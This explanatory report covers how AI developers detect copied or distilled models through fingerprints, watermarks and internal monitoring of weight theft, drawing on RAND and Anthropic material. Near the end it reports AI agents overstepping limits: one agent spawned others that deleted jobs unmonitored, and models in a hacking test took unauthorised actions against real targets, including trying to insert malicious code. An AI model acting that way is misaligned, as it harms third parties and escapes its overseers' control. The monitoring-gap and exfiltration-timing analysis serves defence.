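Measuring how much the answers differ, rather than only whether they differ, helps a little. Models from the same family usually gave more similar answers than models of the same size from different families. But one company's version of Llama 3 was as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is an unrelated OpenAI model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found large differences between copies of the same model, which it attributes to the software that runs them. In that paper's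 tests on smaller models, Gao and colleagues' method detected compression less than 20% of the time.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect model. The tester generates about 100 answers with a reference model, then ranks the suspect's answer among them by its probability under the reference model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. This would suit an owner who wants to send the suspect few prompts, since owners can run their own model as often as they like. However, the test still checks for differences between the models, so a modified copy can fail it.

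Answers also become less distinctive as models grow more alike. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origins gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. An owner should therefore use tests of the full range of answers to choose which products to examine more closely, and rely on secret prompts or the weights for proof.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo script

The most convincing public case depended on a skill so rare that the accused could not have acquired it innocently. In May 2024 the Chinese startup ModelBest, working with researchers at Tsinghua University, released MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model that can read images. On 29 May three students released Llama3-V, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford students apologize after being accused of copying Chinese AI model* (2024). Four days later, a GitHub user pointed out that the two models had the same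 structure and configuration file.

The evidence appears in a Hugging Face discussion that began when a user accused the Llama3-V project of theft. The MiniCPM team found that Llama3-V would run with MiniCPM's code once its parameters were renamed. But the two projects might have shared code legitimately, so the team looked for something Llama3-V could have learned only from MiniCPM's weights.

MiniCPM's developers had trained it to read characters that Chinese scribes wrote on bamboo strips between 475 and 221 BC. They had scanned and labelled the training images themselves and had not released them. Llama3-V could read the characters too. The two models gave identical answers for 87% of 1,000 test images. No other pair of models in the test agreed on any.

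The mistakes were even more revealing. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 1,000 images.

| | Llama3-V right | Llama3-V wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM right | 752 | 12 |
| MiniCPM wrong | 54 | 182 |

If the two models had made their mistakes independently, they would both have been wrong on about 46 images, but they were both wrong on 182. Some of the overlap could come from images that are hard for any model. However, the models gave the same answer on about 870 images and were both right on only 752, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 118. Two models that had learned the script separately might both misread a blurred character, but they would be unlikely to mistake it for the same wrong character so often.

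The students had taken down Llama3-V's page, but thousands of people had already downloaded the model, and the MiniCPM team uploaded a copy so that others could check the results. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that two of the students admitted their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. According to Inside Higher Ed, they apologised on X on 3 June and said they were disappointed in themselves for not checking the work properly.

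The students used MiniCPM's public weights without giving credit. The same evidence would also work if the weights had been stolen, and an owner can prepare it in advance by teaching its model a harmless skill from data that it never publishes.

### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute the following year began with much less direct evidence. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that the Chinese technology company Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model that Alibaba had made public. Huawei had said that it trained Pangu from scratch.

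*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a simple statistic, the standard deviation of their attention weights. Each layer of a language model has four sets of these weights, which help determine which earlier words matter. For each set, the researchers calculated the standard deviation in every layer, producing a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's four curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

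Most other pairs among the 12 models Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave closely matching curves for several models with a known common origin, including a Qwen model that Alibaba made by upcycling, that is, expanding a smaller model into a larger one with many specialised parts. Yoon and colleagues believe Huawei made Pangu the same way.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports in the Chinese outlet TMTPost that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used some open-source code and labelled it properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes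 back on AI model plagiarism claims*. That would explain the notice but not the correlation, which Huawei didn't address in the reported statement.

The correlation is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often independent models score that high. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so a curve across a few dozen layers has far fewer independent values than points. Two unrelated quantities that both rise steadily can have a correlation close to 1. The 12 models form only 66 pairs, too few to show how rare such a high score is. If one independent pair in 100 scored above 0.927, a sample of 65 independent pairs would include no score that high about half the time.

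Later research supports both sides to some extent. In Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, the same statistic identified 99.2% of related models at a 1% false positive rate, so it clearly does detect relatedness. But *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that it couldn't reliably separate independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily around 0.92. The paper uses a normalised scale, which may not match HonestAGI's exactly. Even so, an average of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it isn't strong enough evidence to settle whether the model was copied.

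Uncertainty about who the accusers were made the claim harder to assess. TMTPost describes the author as an unnamed person claiming to be a Korean student at a university in Costa Rica, but the paper lists six names. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. Alibaba, the other company in the dispute, owns the South China Morning Post, which published some of the coverage and disclosed the ownership in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

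Unlike HonestAGI, the MiniCPM team knew how an independently trained model would behave. A model that had never been trained on the unpublished images should have failed to read the script, and the other models did fail. Readers could understand this result without trusting a new statistic, and the students' admission then settled the matter. In the Pangu case, the accusers had a suspicious number but no agreed baseline to compare it with, and the company denied the accusation.

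Both Pangu's and Qwen's weights are public, so researchers can compare the models unit by unit instead of relying on that number. Zhang and Goldstein designed their method to handle upcycling and models with different vocabularies, both of which matter here. A match would be much stronger evidence than four similar curves. Finding no match would weaken the accusation but wouldn't rule out a disguised copy.

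### Waiting for a suspect

Nobody can run these tests until they suspect a product and can download it or send it prompts. The GitHub user needed only four days to expose Llama3-V because its developers had published it and advertised it widely. If a government steals a model and uses it only on its own computers, the owner has no product to test.

An owner could check every product that is open to the public, including those it has no reason to suspect. Suppose it sends one secret prompt to each of 1,000 new services. If an innocent service has a 1% chance of giving the expected reply by accident, about ten would match, along with any real copies that still give that reply. The owner could then send its remaining prompts only to the services that matched, so most services would see just one prompt. If each reply has an 87.5% chance of surviving in a copy, the first round would miss one copy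 in eight, so the owner should repeat it from time to time with a new prompt.

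## How can an owner tell that a rival was trained on its model's outputs?

Tests for copied weights don't detect a distilled student, and secret prompts rarely help either, because a distiller who doesn't know them never collects the planted replies. The student may share only patterns of output with its teacher, such as recurring phrases, typical mistakes and a slight tendency to use certain words. Unrelated models can have some of the same patterns.

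The weakest evidence is a rival model that calls itself by the name of the owner's model. Shared phrasing and errors are somewhat stronger evidence, and statistical comparisons between the two models are stronger still. The strongest technical evidence is a watermark that the owner put in its model's answers and that carries over to the rival model.

### Names, style and mistakes

A chatbot that introduces itself as Claude may have trained on Claude's answers, or on web pages where people posted their conversations with Claude. The answer may also have come from Claude itself, since Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed some customers' requests to Claude. If, say, 60% of models distilled from Claude sometimes used its name and 30% of other models did too, hearing the name would only double the odds of distillation. Not hearing it would also prove little, because a distiller can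 easily remove the name from its data.

It is hard to find a measure of writing style that identifies a model's teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the outputs of five larger models, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Simple measures of text similarity ranked the right teacher above a wrong one about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Choosing the teacher most likely to have written the student's text was also unreliable.

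Grammar was more revealing. The researchers looked for common sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("the final scene of"). A classifier using these sequences picked the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for random guessing. But it could only choose among the five candidates, so it would have picked one of them even if the real teacher wasn't one of them.

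Shared mistakes can be better evidence if they are unusual. A student trained on its teacher's wrong answers could learn to repeat them, much as Llama3-V repeated MiniCPM's misreadings of the bamboo script. An owner should look for questions that its own model gets wrong in a way that unrelated models don't. A popular misconception doesn't help, since both models could have picked it up from the same websites.

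### Comparing a suspect with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing each suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collected answers from several possible teachers and measured how well both versions predicted each answer. The measure is called loss, and it is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Each possible teacher's score is

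score = earlier version's loss − suspect's loss.

Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.00 to 0.80 between the two versions, and the loss on teacher B's answers falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The suspect still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes simply. But its predictions improved more on A's answers, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

The researchers tested this method on 19 students they had trained themselves, with four possible teachers for each, and it picked the right teacher every time. The suspect's loss alone, without the earlier version for comparison, never picked the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers used. The method also worked on seven public models openly trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, even with ten candidates. For one small student, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples.

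Showing that a model had a teacher at all is harder. To test this, Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin. When they set the margin using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students. When they then removed the true teacher from the list, the test correctly flagged none of the remaining candidates. But when they set the margin using only students of other teachers, it wrongly flagged a remaining candidate in five of 19 cases. An owner would therefore need to train some students on its own model's outputs before trusting the result.

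The method also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text supplied by the tester, which many commercial services don't reveal. It works best with the teacher's full reasoning. With only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method failed on all the public models. An owner can supply its own model's hidden reasoning, but an outside researcher usually can't.

Rawat and colleagues found another trace specific to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. They tested whether replacing those characters with codes made o1's text harder for a suspected model to predict. The effect was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.037 for nine other models. Three of those nine showed an effect statistically greater than zero, so the researchers treat this trace as a clue rather than proof. One of the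 researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such tests.

### How a watermark gets into a student

The owner can make the evidence much stronger by adding a secret pattern to its model's answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student can pick up this pattern during training. In their main experiment, the teacher's software did the following before choosing each token:

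1. It combined a secret key with the previous two tokens to produce a number that looks random.
2. It used that number to select a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured tokens.
3. It raised the scores of the favoured tokens, then chose the next token in the usual way.

The higher score multiplied a favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 20. Favoured tokens with a normal combined probability of 25% rose to about 87%. When the model was nearly certain of another word, so that the favoured tokens normally had a combined probability of 0.1%, they rose to only about 2%. The watermark therefore rarely forces a wrong word into a sentence where only one word fits.

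The key gives a different set of favoured tokens for each pair of preceding tokens. For example, "flows" might be a favoured token after "the river" but not after "a river". Readers without the key see no consistent preference for any word.

Training adjusts the student's weights so that it predicts the teacher's text better. If the teacher often wrote "flows" after "the river", the student becomes slightly more likely to write it too. The student can learn thousands of these small preferences without the distiller knowing the key. It learns nothing about which tokens are favoured after word pairs it never saw, because each pair's set of favoured tokens is unrelated to the others. The owner therefore has to test the suspect on text similar to what the distiller probably collected.

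### Counting favoured tokens

To test a suspect model, the owner uses the key to work out which tokens the watermark favoured at each point, then counts how many of them the model produced. If the model never trained on the watermarked text, about 25% of its tokens should match the favoured ones by chance.

Suppose 26.5% of 10,000 independently scored tokens are favoured. The number of standard deviations above the expected share is

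z = (0.265 − 0.25) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 3.5.

An innocent model would score this high less than once in 3,000 tests. With 600,000 tokens, a share of just 25.25% would give a z of about 4.5. Sander and colleagues therefore scored hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than it takes to recognise a watermark in the teacher's own text.

Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 10,000 tokens were only 2,500 different cases, each counted four times, the correct z would be 1.7. A model that wasn't trained on the owner's outputs would score that high about once in 24 tests. The researchers therefore counted each combination of a token and the two before it only once.

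They also ignored any pair of tokens that had already appeared in a watermarked prompt, because a suspect can repeat favoured tokens by copying the prompt. Without this precaution, the test on answers alone gave innocent models an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have been overwhelming evidence against them. With it, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### How much watermarked text is enough?

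In one experiment, a Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers. Researchers then trained Llama 1 models on datasets containing different shares of watermarked text. How well the owner could detect this training depended on that share, on whether the owner could run the suspect model's weights, and on whether the owner had a record of the text the suspect's developer collected.

| What the owner has | Share of training text with watermark | Typical p-value |
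|---|---|---|
| Suspect's weights and the collected text | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Suspect's answers and the collected text | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Suspect's weights only | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Suspect's answers only | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

API logs can therefore help long after the owner has closed a distiller's accounts, since they may contain the text the distiller collected. They can help even if the suspect trained on only a small part of them. In tests with the suspect's weights and a 5% share of watermarked text, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the suspect had trained on 0.1% of the logged text and about 10⁻¹⁶ when it had trained on 5%. An owner that can narrow its logs to the right accounts therefore gets much stronger evidence.

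Further training weakens the watermark but may not remove it. When Sander and colleagues further trained a student on human-written text, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. The choice of test language mattered more. A student trained on watermarked English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when tested in English, but about 0.008 in the language where the test worked worst. An owner that doesn't know which languages and subjects the distiller wanted should test several and combine the results.

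### Newer ways to mark students

The watermark in the 2024 experiment changes the probabilities of the teacher's words, which can make its answers worse. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a watermark that avoids this. The key gives every possible next token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p),

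where p is the token's normal probability. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.4, the values are 0.81 and 0.16, so the first token wins. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still chosen exactly as often as the model intended. With any one key, however, the same context keeps favouring the same tokens, and a student can learn those preferences.

This kind of watermark is weak where the teacher has little choice of words, as in much mathematical reasoning. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a more sensitive test for such cases. They take a small model that has never seen the watermark and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. They repeat the calculation for answers that the teacher produced with the real key and with many decoy keys. They then remove the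 changes that answers from unmarked models also cause, and check which key's remaining changes best match the suspect's.

If the suspect model matches the real key more closely than any of the 999 decoys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, because an innocent model would be equally likely to match any of the 1,000 keys best. To get a p-value this small, the owner has to generate answers with all 1,000 keys, but it can reuse those answers to test other suspects.

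The researchers trained 1,200 student models on maths answers and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. Their test caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the older method. Longer sequences of tokens recur less often, so a student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the key favours after each one. The test still worked after a student was compressed or trained further by trial and error, but continued training on unmarked text could weaken the signal in its answers.

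An owner can also favour words that a student will learn from especially well. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a small stand-in for the student to predict which favoured tokens will have the most effect (*Antidistillation Fingerprinting*). In their most realistic test, they could see only the student's answers, and the student had a different design from the stand-in. The method caught 55% of students, compared with 24% for the older watermark. Neither method flagged any of 100 students trained on unmarked text. With only 100 such students, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the method needs to be tested on more of them before an owner could rely on it to accuse a rival.

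At the strength used in this test, the mark lowered the teacher's accuracy on school maths problems to about 67%, compared with about 80% under a weaker mark. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues therefore expect owners to mark only answers to requests that look like distillation, which requires spotting those requests first.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instead rewrite the teacher's reasoning before the customer receives it. They aim to keep the answer correct, make the text less useful for training, and add a mark that student models pick up. They report essentially no false alarms when detecting the mark.

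### Paraphrasing and mixed teachers

A distiller can weaken a watermark based on exact token sequences by rewriting the teacher's answers before training on them. Sander and colleagues expected some of the signal to survive in a large enough dataset, but their main experiments didn't measure the effect of rewriting. *Asking Back* (2026) describes a mark based on how an assistant behaves in conversation, which could survive a change of wording. Its tests cover 63 student models, including some trained on paraphrased answers.

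Rewriting also makes it unclear which model a test should identify as the teacher. If one company's model writes an answer and another's rewrites it, the student may learn the content from the first and the style from the second. Rawat and colleagues haven't tested which of the two their method would identify. Their method also assumes that each suspect learned from at most one of the candidate teachers.

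Watermarks are better suited to students with several teachers, because each owner can test the student with its own key. In the 2024 results, a student that took only 10% of its training text from a watermarked model was still detectable from its answers alone. An owner that supplied only 1% would probably need the relevant logs.

### Do leading companies watermark their text?

At least two leading companies watermark text. Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to Sander and colleagues (2026). Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Neither company is known to have adopted its watermark specifically to catch distillers. Chang and colleagues link text watermarks to new rules that encourage companies to make AI-generated content recognisable.

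A watermark introduced in August would not be in the answers that distillers collected from Claude between February and July. None of the public accusations from that period cites a watermark as evidence. Student models trained on the outputs of newer Claude models could carry one, but only Anthropic or someone it gives the key to could test for it.

### Innocent ways to resemble a teacher

Developers often train on other models' outputs without knowing it. People post chatbot answers online, and Sander and colleagues note that workers paid to write training examples sometimes have ChatGPT write them. A watermark found in a rival's model shows that the owner's text reached the training data, but not that the rival collected it deliberately.

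*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes an AI system that searches papers, model descriptions and code for every model or dataset that contributed to a release. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 confirmed connections, including some the developers didn't know about. For example, according to the main paper on DR Tulu, a research model, its training data came from OpenAI models. But some of that data came from another project, whose code uses Claude by default. A test that found traces of Claude in DR Tulu could therefore be correct even if DR Tulu's developers had never sent Claude a request.

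Two models can also resemble each other because a third influenced both, which can lead an owner to suspect the wrong company. When Rawat and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, OpenAI's downloadable model, the closest matches were DeepSeek-R1 and a model from Alibaba. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's o1 influenced all three. The researchers consider this result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison. They also found hints, which they consider preliminary, that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on o1's outputs and that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

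Models trained on the same public text can also resemble each other without any copying. IBTimes UK notes in its report on GPT-6 Astra that similar outputs alone don't establish that DeepSeek or Moonshot trained on OpenAI's answers.

More sensitive watermark tests will catch more distillers, but also more developers whose data happens to include a few marked answers. An owner could reduce this problem by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects, because text marked with that key would be rare on the public web. The text could still reach a company that bought transcripts from a reseller, so the watermark would show which accounts the text came from, but not who had used it for training.

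### Controls for a fair test

A fair test needs comparisons that would expose each innocent explanation.

| Comparison | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Student trained on the same teacher's unmarked answers | Whether the test detects the watermark or just the teacher's style |
| Decoy keys that the owner never used | Whether the suspect would match any key |
| Earlier version of the suspect | Whether it already wrote this way before the alleged copying |
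| Models released before the teacher | Whether the habit was common before the teacher existed |
| List of candidates without the suspected teacher | Whether the method accuses somebody every time |

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a good example of the first comparison, using students trained on text from marked and unmarked versions of two teachers. The detector flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of texts from students of the marked versions, but only 1.4% and 1.3% from students of the unmarked ones. One flagged text would be weak evidence against a model, because about one in every 70 texts from an innocent student would also be flagged. But style alone would be a very poor explanation for 80 flagged texts out of 100.

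Comparing a student with the wrong reference model can give wrong results. Rawat and colleagues tested students built from Llama models that had already been trained to follow instructions. When they used a version without that training as the reference, their accuracy for one of two teachers fell from 100% to zero. A similar problem can arise because an ordinary assistant might already behave in a way that resembles the mark. The *Asking Back* experiments avoid this by starting with students that haven't yet learned to act as assistants.

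### What developers publish themselves

Sometimes a rival's developer discloses which model's outputs it trained on. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use.

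Some of the papers give details that no statistical test could recover. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models. OpenAI could have learned of both projects by reading the papers, long before Reuters reviewed them.

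Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that researchers in a Chinese military intelligence unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely on military networks. GPT-3.5's owner could not have tested that model from outside, but the researchers described it in a published paper. An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents, many linked to China's military.

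A published admission is strong evidence of how the model it describes was trained, but it doesn't always show a breach of the rules. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and a university experiment might not compete with OpenAI. A paper about one Qwen model also doesn't show how Alibaba trained its others. According to NDTV, Chinese developers have asked their government where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins.

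The documents also do not establish how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Owners may have to read code as well as papers. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the main paper on Olmo 3, an American research model, described some of its training data only in general terms. They learned from the names of data files in a training script that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had helped produce that data. Across the four releases they studied, 75% to 82% of the confirmed connections led to models or datasets from other organisations. These projects were unusually open, and the researchers could find only what somebody had disclosed, so a company with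 no recorded connection to a teacher may just have published less.

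## What does internal monitoring catch that outside signals miss?

Someone who steals a model's weights and runs them privately may publish nothing, sell nothing and never send the owner a request. The only evidence may then be in the owner's systems, such as a record of who opened the file or a surge in outgoing data. Internal monitoring can also detect the theft while the copying is under way. Outside signals of weight theft usually come after the copy has left, when the owner can no longer get it back.

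### Logs, limits, accounts and decoys

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that even developers with basic security log which account opens the weights and when, and that better-protected developers record every sensitive action in a log that staff can add to but not edit. But a log is only useful if someone checks it. Google's logs held the evidence against Linwei Ding for more than a year before anyone searched them.

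Logs are easier to check when few people can copy the weights. RAND suggests allowing at most 20 people to do so and having several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. Owners sometimes have to move the weights, for example to a new data centre, and judged by size alone, that transfer looks like theft. If every legitimate copy has a recorded approval, staff can concentrate on the transfers without one. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the weights could never be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

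Limits and alarms on outgoing data rely on the size of the weights. A leading model takes up a terabyte or more, while a typical answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. An alarm helps only if staff respond in time, but a limit slows the thief even if nobody notices the theft. These controls do little to protect the know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says this know-how can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

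Owners also monitor staff accounts for sign-ins from unusual places, sudden changes in activity and access to files unrelated to the person's job. This can expose an outsider using a stolen password. It is less effective against an employee who works with the weights every day, because opening them is normal. Colleagues may notice more than software. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

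The last layer is a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Decoys cause very few false alarms, because almost anyone who opens one is an intruder. If a thief finds one real file and three convincing decoys and opens them in random order, the chance of opening a decoy first is 75%. The chance is zero for an insider who knows which file is real. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective.

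### Which attackers can monitoring catch?

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and describes a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Attacker class | Who it includes | Monitoring and limits added at the matching level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Log of which accounts open the weights |
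| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Uneditable records of sensitive actions; control of stray copies |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Alerts for unusual activity, staff screening, decoys, limits on some outputs |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits built into hardware; alerts for anything outside known patterns |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

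At level 3, monitoring software looks for activity that seems suspicious. At level 4, it flags any activity that staff haven't already identified as legitimate. The level 4 approach is better at catching new methods of attack, but it produces a lot of false alarms until staff have catalogued the normal activity, and it is practical only on systems that do a few simple things.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies are at roughly level 3, which should stop most criminals but not a determined state. Anthropic's own assessment is similar. Its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states combining several previously unknown software flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary on rud.is. Anthropic says no leading developer can reliably stop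 such attackers.

### What Anthropic says it now does

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time. The controls included a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. If the system detects unusual traffic that might be a theft, it can block the transfer. Anthropic aims to make the limits so low that a thief who has already taken over much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights undetected.

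The August 2026 report lists ten controls, including central monitoring for unusual activity and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. But the monitoring doesn't yet cover everything. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all the company's critical AI development. AI would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or Anthropic's own models.

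Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. The check could reveal that an attacker had tampered with a model on Anthropic's servers, but it would not detect a stolen copy running elsewhere. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

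Gaps in monitoring coverage matter so much for theft because nothing goes missing when a model's weights are copied. In one incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and the agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. The monitoring system covered neither the employee nor these agents. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, according to rud.is.

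When a monitor breaks, the lack of alerts can also look like a lack of problems. For eleven months, a setting switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests. It affected about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's contractors, and it also stopped the system from recording which requests the filters would have flagged. Mandiant recommends an alert for any log that stops unexpectedly, partly because intruders sometimes erase or disable logs. It also advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately, so that an intruder who controls one machine can't destroy the only copy.

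### How fast can the weights leave?

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a good home connection, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours.

A thief copying the full set of weights at 10 megabits per second needs about nine days. The owner has to detect the theft within that time to prevent the loss of the full set.

Mandiant's median dwell times for 2025 were 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage. Suppose the thief starts copying on arrival and has the same chance of being caught every day. The chance that the owner detects the intrusion before the copying ends is then

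1 − 2^(−copying time ÷ median dwell time).

| Speed | Time to copy one terabyte | Caught in time, 14-day median | Caught in time, 122-day median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 37% | 5% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 99% | 41% |

Ordinary detection is therefore far too slow unless something also slows the copying. The real odds may be better, because most intruders need time to find the weights, and a large transfer is easier to notice than the activity in a typical break-in. They could be worse if the thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND warns that a compressed copy, or even part of a model, might be useful, and advises owners to plan as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. At that size, copying them would take about two hours at 100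 megabits per second.

For its fourth security level, RAND suggests limiting all outgoing data each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. Copying out all the weights would then take 20 years, or two years if a tenth of the data were enough, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

Limits on individual people are weaker. In RAND's example, each approved researcher can take out one gigabyte a month, for up to 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte of weights, but 50 accounts could do it in 20 months. That is 60% of the weights each year, far above the 1% total that RAND suggests elsewhere for the same kind of access. An owner therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each person, in case an attacker takes over many accounts.

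RAND's experts also disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not stop thieves and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

### A thief who keeps quiet

A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its design to use stolen weights privately. RAND notes that it might be possible to work out the design from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that the computing cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could afford to use the model without selling access to it.

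If a government kept a stolen model on its own computers, the owner might learn of the theft only through a defector, a foreign intelligence service or a careless publication, and can't count on any of these.

Internal monitoring may miss such a thief too. RAND says most intrusions by the most capable and persistent attackers last years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Mandiant's median of 122 days leaves out undiscovered espionage, so it may be much too low for the theft of a leading model.

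### What happens beyond the owner's systems

Internal monitoring, in turn, misses what happens outside the owner's systems. Once a copy of the model is running on someone else's machines, the owner's network and storage logs don't record its use. They also can't show that a rival has bought transcripts of customers' conversations, or what a customer did with an answer.

Internal monitoring can also miss misuse that runs through suppliers' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models without permission. They had access to one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. This is probably the same incident as the Discord group's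 use of Mythos. If so, the report confirms that the first warning came from outside. Monitoring of Anthropic's core network could easily have missed the access because it ran through the suppliers' systems.

Outside testers can also see things that the owner's staff don't. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, according to rud.is, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the institute reported the incident on 4 August, ten days after the tests began.

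After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched records that its automatic monitoring had only sampled. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found the three break-ins. In a later letter, the office of Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic hadn't said which period, models and kinds of test the search covered. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether there were other break-ins.

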